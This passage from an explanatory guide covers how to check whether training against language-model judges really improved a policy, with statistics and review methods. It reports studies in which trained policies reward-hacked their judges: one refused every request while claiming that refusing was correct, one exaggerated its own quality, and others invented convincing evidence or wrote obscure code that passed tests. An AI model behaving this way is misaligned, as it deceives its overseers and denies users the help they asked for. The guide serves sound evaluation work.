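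Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge both scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts. The researchers prompted the judges to consider how precisely a response carried out the instruction before considering its helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. This makes the study more relevant to instruction following than the medical studies, although the judges gave each response a single overall score instead of a verdict on each requirement.

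The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test, and what happened to the policies trained with them. The agreement scores are Krippendorff's alpha values, which correct for chance much as kappa does, scaled so that 100 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
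| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. Using larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. Penalizing policies for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

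With the two reasoning judges in the last rows, both scores kept rising. The reference judge's score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The gains depended on long reasoning. The 8B judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, and a version that wrote only 43 led to reward hacking. A 1.7B reasoning judge also failed to prevent a decline.

Agreement on the fixed test predicted these outcomes poorly. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but training with them produced very different policies. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table.

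### What the policy had learned

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored well, but when Liu and colleagues read 100 of its responses, they found that it consistently refused the task and asserted that refusing was correct. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, the policy declined. The reference judge reasoned that declining was correct and gave the response 9 out of 9.

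If all 100 responses in a random sample have the same fault, the true rate of that fault is almost certainly above 97%, so a user would have noticed it on the first prompt. A lower rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

The reference judge missed it, which isn't very surprising. The training judge had learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning and probably copied its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit the other. Arena-Hard should have been a better test because its newer version uses a different judge (GPT-4.1) and different prompts, and it compares two responses instead of giving scores from 0 to 9. The table gives the results with and without style control, which corrects for length and formatting.

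| Model | Creative writing | Creative writing, no style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama policy, judge compares pairs | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama policy, judge scores one response | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 22.8% | 27.4% | 16.2% |

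The refusing policy, in the third row, is an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5. Style control raised its score, so it did not reveal the problem. The policy in the second row, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, came close to o3 on both halves of the benchmark. Like the refusing policy, it relied on misleading the judge, partly by exaggerating its own quality.

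The grading prompt already told the judge to give very low marks to any response written to win a high score, because Liu and colleagues had seen such responses in early runs. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this behaviour, but the reference judge still missed it.

Changing the judge, the prompts or the scoring format therefore did not reveal a fault that any reader would see. Adding judges is worthwhile but can't replace reading the outputs, because even requiring several judges to agree may not be enough. In the mathematics experiments in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, judges from three model families had to agree before accepting an answer, and they still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

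The result doesn't show how common such failures are. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored differently on Arena-Hard, so the outcome may depend heavily on the starting model. Still, the result casts some doubt on other evidence for reasoning judges. Whitehouse and colleagues found an advantage for them on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and only reading the responses could rule out that some of it was false.

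Another worry about stronger judges is that training with them can fail without warning. When the policy was trained with non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores fell, which would have warned a developer that something was wrong. The scores did not fall with reasoning judges, even though the policy had become useless.

Reading outputs helps only if it influences the decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The rewards used in training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so judges weren't the only possible cause. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released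 the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The testers' impression was right but probably too vague to outweigh the numbers. They hadn't explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, and no evaluation used in the release decision measured it.

### How to review a sample

Manual review can turn such impressions into evidence that others can check. It works best with two samples. A random sample shows what the policy usually writes and how often each fault occurs. A targeted sample contains the responses most likely to have a fault, such as the longest, the shortest, those with the highest rewards, and those on which two judges disagree. Reviewers should count faults in each sample separately, because a fault found in 30% of the highest-scoring responses may be much rarer overall.

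It also matters which checkpoint reviewers read. In Liu and colleagues' runs, reviewers reading responses from step 500 might have missed the behaviour, because scores began to climb quickly only after step 700. A sudden rise in the score is therefore a good reason to read more responses.

For each prompt, the reader should see one response from the untrained policy and one from the trained policy, in random order and without labels. The untrained response shows whether a fault is new. If the shop's original chatbot already implied delivery dates in a tenth of its replies and the new one does so at the same rate, training didn't introduce the fault. The responses are unlabeled because a reader who knows which policy is new may look for improvements or for faults.

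Readers can sometimes tell the policies apart even when the labels are hidden, for example if every trained reply opens with "I completely understand your frustration". A simple check is to have them guess which response came from the trained policy. If they are right much more than half the time, hiding the labels didn't work, and any report of the results should include this.

Readers should first read the outputs without the rubric and note anything wrong in their own words. This lets them catch faults that no criterion covers, such as a polite reply that never tells the shop's customer what happens next. They then sort the notes into categories and write a definition and an example for each. For the shop, the categories might be "implies a delivery date", "gives no next step", "praises itself", "refuses" and "other".

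*Machine Bullshit* (2025) counted four kinds of misleading language that an average score can hide: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, but all four kinds became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks.

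Once the categories are fixed, reviewers should draw a new random sample to measure how often each fault occurs. The first sample would give a biased estimate, because a fault became a category only if it appeared in that sample. Two people then label every response in the new sample independently. They calculate their agreement before discussing any cases, then settle disagreements by discussion or with a third reader. The annotators for IF-RewardBench, who had training and written constraints to check, reached a kappa of 0.67. If two readers' kappa is much lower than that on one category, its definition probably needs rewriting.

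It also helps to check the readers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) collected repeat ratings for 200 pairs of responses to measure agreement. They also planted responses that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated these lower than the response beside them more than 97% of the time, so most of the crowdworkers were paying attention.

### How many responses to read

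A review can find a common fault with a fairly small sample. If a fault appears in a share p of responses, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of responses with the fault | 20 read | 50 read | 100 read | 300 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

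Reading fifty responses gives a 92% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that occurs in 5% of responses. If the fault occurs in only 1%, a sample of that size will probably contain no examples.

These figures assume that the reader notices every case. If the reader notices only 70% of cases, the chance of finding a fault that occurs in 5% of outputs falls from 92% to 83%. Adding a second reader who also notices 70% of cases, and whose misses are independent of the first reader's, raises it to 90%.

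Finding no cases of a fault in a sample doesn't prove that the policy never produces it. If 100 responses contain no cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a policy with that rate would produce 100 responses without the fault about 5% of the time. In general, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses read. If a shop sends 10,000 replies a month, a 3% rate would mean that 300 customers receive a promise the shop can't keep.

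Measuring a small improvement takes far more reading. Suppose 60% of the untrained policy's responses meet every requirement and 65% of the trained policy's do. To have an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers need this many responses from each policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, n is about 1,470, provided the samples are independent. The number depends heavily on the size of the gain:

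| True change in the share meeting every requirement | Responses needed from each policy |
|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | About 1,470 |
| 51.4% to 58.1% | About 860 |
| 60% to 70% | About 350 |
| 60% to 80% | About 80 |

The second row shows the gain that He and colleagues reported on AdvancedIF. With only 100 responses from each policy, the margin of error on a difference between 60% and 65% would be about ±13 points, so reviewers couldn't distinguish a five-point gain from no gain.

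Using the same prompts for both policies usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose training turns a failure into a pass on 15% of prompts and a pass into a failure on 10%. The net gain is still five points, but about 780 prompts are enough, because prompts on which both policies pass or both fail no longer add noise.

Readers' mistakes make a real improvement harder to detect. If readers correctly judge 90% of passing responses and 90% of failing ones, a true rise from 60% to 65% looks like a rise from 58% to 62%. Detecting it then takes about 2,350 independent responses from each policy instead of 1,470.

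If two readers each spend two minutes on a response, comparing 1,470 responses from each of two policies takes 196 hours in total, while reading 50 from each takes less than seven. Manual review can therefore quickly show what kinds of failure a policy has, but measuring a small gain this way takes much longer. Developers can reduce the reading time by combining a smaller set of human labels with a judge's scores.

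### A benchmark graded by people

For the human-graded evaluation described in *Instruction Following*, Scale AI had more than 40 people write over 2,500 prompts without help from language models. Reviewers cut these to about 1,500, and a final audit left 1,054. The prompts were requests for things like poems, recipes, social media posts and lists in a set format. Scale AI kept them private because it considered public benchmarks, including IFEval, prone to overfitting.

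Annotators answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each response and then compared two models' responses overall on a seven-point scale. Three people did each task separately, further reviewers checked the ratings in two stages, and auditors reviewed a random 10% of the finished tasks. A disagreement between the yes-or-no answers and the overall comparison could reveal something that the 12 questions missed.

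Scale AI paired each model with every other at least 50 times. The leaderboard's 19 models form 171 pairs, so the full comparison would take at least 8,550 tasks and 25,650 sets of ratings. Even with this many ratings, the scores didn't separate similar models. OpenAI's o1 came first with 91.96, but the models in third to seventh place were within 1.7 points of one another, with margins of error of about 1.4 to 1.8 points.

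Scale AI retired the evaluation in January 2025, so it has no results for current models. It compared finished models from different developers, not the same policy before and after training, but the same method would suit that comparison too. With only two policies, readers could spend all their time on how those two differ.

### What human readers miss

People disagree more about some faults than others. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in responses from several models. Their agreement, measured by another chance-corrected statistic, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Recognising a refusal takes less work than checking a fact. The policy that refused everything was therefore unusually easy for readers to identify, and a reply that is only slightly too defensive would be harder to spot.

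A poor overall impression of a response can also affect how people rate it on individual criteria. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response written for a different prompt, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to report factual errors or contradictions in it, neither of which depends on the prompt. Similarly, a reader irritated by a reply to the shop's customer may mark it as both defensive and cold when it is only one of the two. Having different people grade different criteria would reduce this effect, but it takes more readers.

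Confident writing makes some errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid that instruction from the crowdworkers who labeled the responses. They compared the crowdworkers' labels with their own careful labels for 300 examples of each error type. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, although that could partly be because better responses sound more confident.

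Assertiveness made no significant difference to how often people reported formatting errors, which in this study included breaking a length limit. A confident tone may therefore do little to hide a fourth bullet point. But assertiveness did make people less likely to report that a response misrepresented information from the prompt, so a reader could overlook that a confident reply has changed the terms of the shop's refund policy.

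Long responses cause similar problems. People often take shortcuts when checking is hard, and earlier research found that they sometimes approve flawed answers because the answers are wordy. Fatigue probably makes this worse. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators only two responses at a time because they expected five to overload them and make them less engaged. Short sessions and a random reading order also help, because readers otherwise give the least care to the responses they read last.

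### Errors that become harder to spot

Training can also change the errors themselves, so that the same readers catch fewer of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used rewards meant to resemble human approval to train policies on two tasks, answering a question about a long story and arguing for the answer, or writing a program. People then judged whether the answers were right, without knowing which policy had written them. The correct answers were already known.

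The table shows how often people accepted an answer that was wrong:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. On the story questions, they learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read, and wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

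*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes how the policies came to behave this way. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. Without the information needed to answer correctly, the policies could only learn to be persuasive.

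The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer starting model and the full stories. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again, most of the accuracy gain disappeared, but the reward hacking didn't return. Missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the change of model or prompting may also have mattered.

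The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They argued that many developers also have to shorten their training texts. They said they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe, or have people evaluate the new policy.

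The critique makes it much less likely that ordinary training has effects this large. It doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these policies, since the evaluators did have the stories. But they had only three minutes, and a typical story was about 5,000 tokens long, so at ordinary reading speed they could read only about a fifth of it.

Readers can usually tell whether a response followed instructions from the prompt and the response alone. They can more easily miss a violation when the rule is in a long system prompt or appeared many messages earlier. A reader in a hurry may then accept "you'll have it before the weekend" because it answers the customer's question and no nearby instruction forbids such a promise. Reviewers can reduce this risk by allowing enough time to read the whole conversation and by marking the sentence that meets or breaks each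 requirement, so that a second reader can check it against the rule.

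## How can one tell whether a training run brought a real improvement?

No single check can show that training improved a policy. Two judges and a public benchmark gave high scores to a policy that refused ordinary requests. An accurate judge can give full marks to an empty reply, and hurried readers accept wrong answers. So a developer needs several checks with different weaknesses, and has to make some of the choices about them before seeing results.

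### Settle the claim and the test first

The developer starts by writing down what the run should achieve. For the shop's chatbot, the claim might be that on complaints from shops outside the training data, the share of replies meeting every stated requirement will rise by at least five percentage points, with no loss of overall quality. This defines an all-or-nothing score, the smallest gain that matters and the kind of prompt. The plan should also include the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the number of responses that people will label.

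A developer who checks many scores without a plan can easily find a gain that is due to luck. If ten unrelated scores each have a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck, a run that changed nothing will show at least one gain about 40% of the time.

The test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts and include kinds of requirement that training left out, because some of what training teaches is tied to the exact form of the constraints. Testing on a random tenth held back from the training set shows little more than whether the policy memorised its prompts. Yang and colleagues trained on one collection of medical prompts and tested on the hard subset of HealthBench. For science, they kept only the 368 test prompts that did not appear in the training data.

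The test rubrics should have a different author from the training rubrics. If one model writes both, it may omit the same requirement from each, such as that a reply to a shop's customer should include a next step. The reference judge should come from a different developer than the training judge, preferably one whose models make mistakes on different items, and its grading prompt should be worded differently.

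### Score several checkpoints

The last checkpoint may not be the best, so the reference judge should grade several checkpoints. Yang and colleagues' reference judge cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, grading 500 responses from each of ten checkpoints would cost about $120 if each call used 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score makes the result look better than it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Checkpoints scored on the same prompts share some of their error, which reduces this bias without removing it. The developer can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on half of the test prompts and reporting its score on the other half.

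The step at which a model scores best may differ from one run to the next. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes two 200-step training runs on school mathematics that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. One run peaked at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other reached its best score at the last step.

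### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose a stopping point without any judge. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares the policy's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour when it can read the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts with the rubric in the system prompt and writes ten responses to each. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those responses with the rubric in view and with the prompt alone:

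gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view, so they are normally more probable with the rubric than without it, and the gap is negative. If the average log-probability per token is −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.65 times as likely. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric.

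In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the weak training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated what a developer would lose by stopping at the gap's peak in the medical runs with the weak judge. For policies of three sizes, the loss was at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. Stopping at the gap's peak was better, but both losses were small in these runs.

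A closing gap could also mean that the rubric-guided responses were getting worse. To test this, the researchers had the panel grade those responses. In the medical run, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, so their quality stayed steady. Longer responses can't explain the results either, because length grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

The gap can't show that the rubric is right, because it treats the rubric-guided responses as the target, so anything the rubric omits is missing from the target too. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the panel preferred the untrained policy's responses when it compared responses without the rubric. The gap may also be less useful for instruction following. When the criteria mostly restate the prompt, showing them to the policy probably changes little, so the gap would start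 near zero.

### Add a control run, a holistic comparison and a length check

The untrained policy should answer the same test prompts as the trained one, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Even then, a gain may not come from the judge's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work with automatic verifiers in which policies improved substantially even when the rewards were spurious.

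A control run with random rewards measures how much of the gain doesn't come from the judge's verdicts. One way to randomize the rewards is to shuffle the 16 in each group before calculating the advantages, which keeps the advantages the same size but breaks their link to the responses. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 66% in the control run and to 70% in the real run, the judge's verdicts account for only about four of the ten points. Even those four could fail to reflect a real improvement, because only in the real run can the model learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly passes.

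For the holistic comparison, a judge reads both policies' responses in both orders, without seeing the rubric. The judge's prompt should not describe the faults the developer expects to find, since that would bias the verdict.

To check the effect of length, the developer first compares the median response length before and after training. On prompts without a length limit, the developer can also ask the untrained policy for responses as long as the trained policy's. If this raises its scores as much as training did, training may have taught the policy little except to write more.

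### Correct the judge's scores with human labels

People should then label a random sample of responses from each policy, criterion by criterion and without knowing which policy produced them. The labels estimate the gain directly and show how often the judge errs on each policy.

This step is still necessary when the agreement score is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no true difference. Tests on the uncorrected judge scores often came out significant anyway. For ratings on a scale, the risk of such a false positive was highest at values of 0.80 to 0.90 on several agreement measures, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but did not remove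 it.

The correction for yes-or-no verdicts follows from counting how a response can pass. Let θ be the true pass rate. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of good responses that it passes, and its false-pass rate, f, is the share of bad responses that it passes. The pass rate p that the judge reports is then:

p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for the true rate gives:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 60% of the untrained policy's replies to the shop's customers meet the requirements. The judge passes 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, so the measured pass rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65%. Training leaves the true rate at 60%, but the policy learns to write bad replies that the judge passes 45% of the time, so the measured pass rate rises to 75%.

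| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 45% |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 65% | 75% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 73% |
| Corrected with error rates measured on the same policy | 60% | 60% |

Correcting with the old error rates is worse than not correcting at all, because it turns a false gain of 10 points into one of 13. The formula divides by s − f, which is 0.75 here, so it magnifies any false gain in p. One can tell that nothing improved only by newly labeling the trained policy's replies. A 25-point rise in false passes is plausible, since *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found a slightly larger one.

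Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to language-model judges. They also give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in s and f. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-pass rate of 30%, getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels.

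They assume that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled responses and the test responses, because the judge and its prompt haven't changed. That is reasonable when the two sets of responses are similar, but it is a poor assumption when the labelled responses come from the untrained policy, because training against a judge can change which mistakes the judge makes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' judge scores with the same error rates can make the comparison less accurate, even when neither model has trained against the judge. The paper compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased those deficits to 33.0 and 21.8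 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero even though Gemma was the more accurate model.

Fiedler recommends reporting s − f separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting any correction. In the shop's example, s − f falls from 0.75 to 0.50, from which the developer would learn that the old error rates no longer apply. A small difference in s − f between the models doesn't prove that they can safely share error rates. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for that difference included zero, but the shared correction still favoured Qwen.

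The formula fails completely if s is no higher than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. It also helps little when a judge rarely detects failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could be almost anything until people check.

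### Combine a few labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels without estimating s and f. It takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of responses and subtracts the amount by which the judge overrated the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled responses − (judge's rate on labelled responses − people's rate on labelled responses)

For example, the judge might pass 75% of 1,000 unlabelled replies from the trained policy. On another 200 replies, it passes 72% and people pass 58%. The judge's pass rate on those 200 is 14 points too high, so subtracting 14 points from 75% gives an estimate of 61%. The human labels alone would give 58%, but the judge's lower pass rate on the labelled replies suggests that they were slightly worse than usual.

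Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction and with a refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses)

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0, it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match people's. Applying their formulas to the shop's example, with 200 labelled replies and 1,000 unlabelled ones for each policy, gives these 95% margins of error in percentage points:

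| Method | Untrained policy, 20% false passes | Trained policy, 45% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.9 | ±11.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 | ±6.6 |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 | ±5.8 |

For the trained policy, the Rogan–Gladen correction does much worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem on real data. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena for their correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

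PPI++ does best in both columns, but the judge contributes less after training. Arawjo gives a formula for how many times more labels people would need to match the same precision without the judge:

1 / (1 − ρ² × share of responses without labels)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example, ρ² falls from 0.59 to 0.32, so the judge makes 200 labels as informative as about 400 before training but only about 270 afterwards. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

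Prediction-powered inference needs new labels as much as the other correction does. With labels from the untrained policy only, it would subtract the old 5-point bias from the trained policy's 75% and give 70%. The method can also struggle when a judge is very poor, as Fiedler's biology test shows. Even with separate labels for each model, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, almost three times the true gap.

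The labels also have to be a random sample. If reviewers label only the longest or most suspicious replies, they will find more faults but misestimate the judge's average error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label next, and develops a ranking method that allows for such influence. Very small samples are also risky. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to apply the correction, and more are better.

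With 200 labels from each policy, PPI++ and separate samples give a margin of about ±7.5 points on the difference between the two policies. That is small enough to detect a false gain of 10 points, but too large to confirm a real gain of five.

### Measure the uncertainty over prompts

Comparing the policies prompt by prompt narrows the margin of error, just as it reduces the reading in a manual review. The developer gives each prompt a value of +1 if only the trained policy passes, −1 if only the untrained one does, and 0 otherwise. The 95% interval for the gain is approximately:

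average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences / √number of prompts

In the earlier example, where 15% of prompts improve and 10% get worse, 500 prompts give a gain of 5 points with a margin of ±4.4. Treating the same results as two independent samples, with pass rates of 60% and 65%, would widen the margin to ±6.0, and the developer could no longer rule out zero gain. Having people label both policies' responses to the same prompts can narrow the margin in the same way, and Arawjo provides paired tests that also correct for the judge's errors.

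Verdicts on criteria from the same prompt are not independent, so eight criteria on each of 500 prompts provide less information than 4,000 independent verdicts. A common solution is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies across them. Each sample should be drawn by whole prompt rather than by single criterion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly draws whole scientific papers, each with all its pairs of review comments, and also draws new values for the judge's error rates each time.

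The bootstrap is less suitable for small tests. In Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals were nearly always too narrow. For paired yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the formula above.

### Repeat the training run

An interval over prompts shows how one checkpoint would do on new prompts. It doesn't show whether the training method would work again. Repeating the run with other seeds does, and the variation can be very large or very small:

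| Study | Runs | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) | 3 | Accuracy ranged over 7.7 points |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) | 3 per method | Standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) | 3 per method | Average scores stable to about 0.4 points |

The last two studies are about mathematics, where automatic verifiers supply the reward, so the small variation they found may not carry over to training against a judge. The first study is closer to instruction following in that it measured how often responses left out a requested answer line, and this share varied from 3% to 41%. Its accuracy range exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe, but the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly varied. A developer therefore can't assume that one score is stable because another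 score from the same runs is.

A developer comparing two training methods should use the same seeds for both, so that each pair of runs gives one difference. *The Illusion of Diversity* reports gains of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points over GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average is 2.2, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 2.6.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares another method with GRPO on competition mathematics. In the main run, the method's single-attempt accuracy was 1.0 point higher than GRPO's, but with the other two seeds it was 0.1 and 0.5 points lower. The average gain is 0.1 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 2.1, so the main run alone would have been misleading. With 256 attempts per problem, the method outperformed GRPO on all three seeds.

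Three runs with different seeds give wide intervals unless their results agree closely, but even a second run can show that a gain was luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends measuring the variation between seeds before comparing recipes, to avoid spending weeks explaining differences that would disappear with another seed.

### What each check catches and costs

The table matches the checks to the failures described in earlier sections. The labelling estimate assumes two readers who each spend two minutes on each response. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs used 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half, which is a guide to the compute another training run would need.

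| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed beforehand | A lucky gain picked from many scores | Faults in the chosen score | A few hours of planning |
| Separate prompts and rubrics | Gains tied to the training constraints | Omissions common to both sets of rubrics | Writing and checking new rubrics |
| Reference judge at several checkpoints | Tricks that fool only the training judge, and late declines | Refusals or false claims that both judges accept | About $120 in the earlier example |
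| Self-internalization gap | A policy that has stopped learning the rubric | Anything missing from the rubric | 3,000 responses per checkpoint, no judge |
| Control run | Gains unrelated to the judge's verdicts | Reward hacking | One more training run |
| Holistic comparison and length check | Padding and empty replies | Small violations in well-written replies | Two judge calls per prompt |
| Human labels on both policies | A rise in false passes | Rare faults, and errors that people overlook | About 27 hours for 200 responses from each |
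| More seeds | A lucky or unlucky run | Faults that appear in every run | One training run per seed |

A developer who can't afford both a control run and human labels should probably keep the labels, because they test whether there is a gain, while the control run helps to explain it.

### When programs, judges and readers disagree

Different results can both be correct. If the trained policy sounds less defensive but exceeds the word limit more often, the judge's scores for tone can improve while the program's scores for length get worse. Averaging the two would hide both changes.

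When the results conflict on a criterion, which to trust depends on what the criterion requires. For word counts and exact phrases, the program's result should be used, once someone has checked that it isn't failing replies for something trivial like bold text. For tone and implied promises, people should decide. The first readers can still be wrong, because the judge may have applied a rule they missed in a long conversation. A third reader should therefore see the criterion and the sentence each side relies on, without knowing which verdict came from the judge. The third reader should also review some cases on which everyone agreed, since the judge and the first readers may have made the same mistake.

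If the trained policy's replies meet more criteria but readers prefer the untrained policy, the rubric is probably missing a criterion. The readers' notes should show which one, and the developer can add it and train again. The next evaluation needs new prompts, because the old ones have influenced the rubric.

A large gain in the reference judge's scores that does not appear in the human labels is a strong sign of reward hacking, particularly if the false-pass rate has risen. Having people label a sample of outputs from an earlier checkpoint may show that the policy was better before it learned to exploit the judge.

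Sometimes there are too few labels to tell whether the policy improved. The judge's scores might show a 10-point gain while the corrected estimate is 1 point, with a margin of ±7.5. This rules out the 10-point gain but is compatible with the five-point gain the developer hoped for. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable answer. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would take about 1,250 labels from each policy and a proportionally larger set of judge scores. If that is too expensive, the developer should report the 1-point estimate with its margin and not claim that the policy improved.
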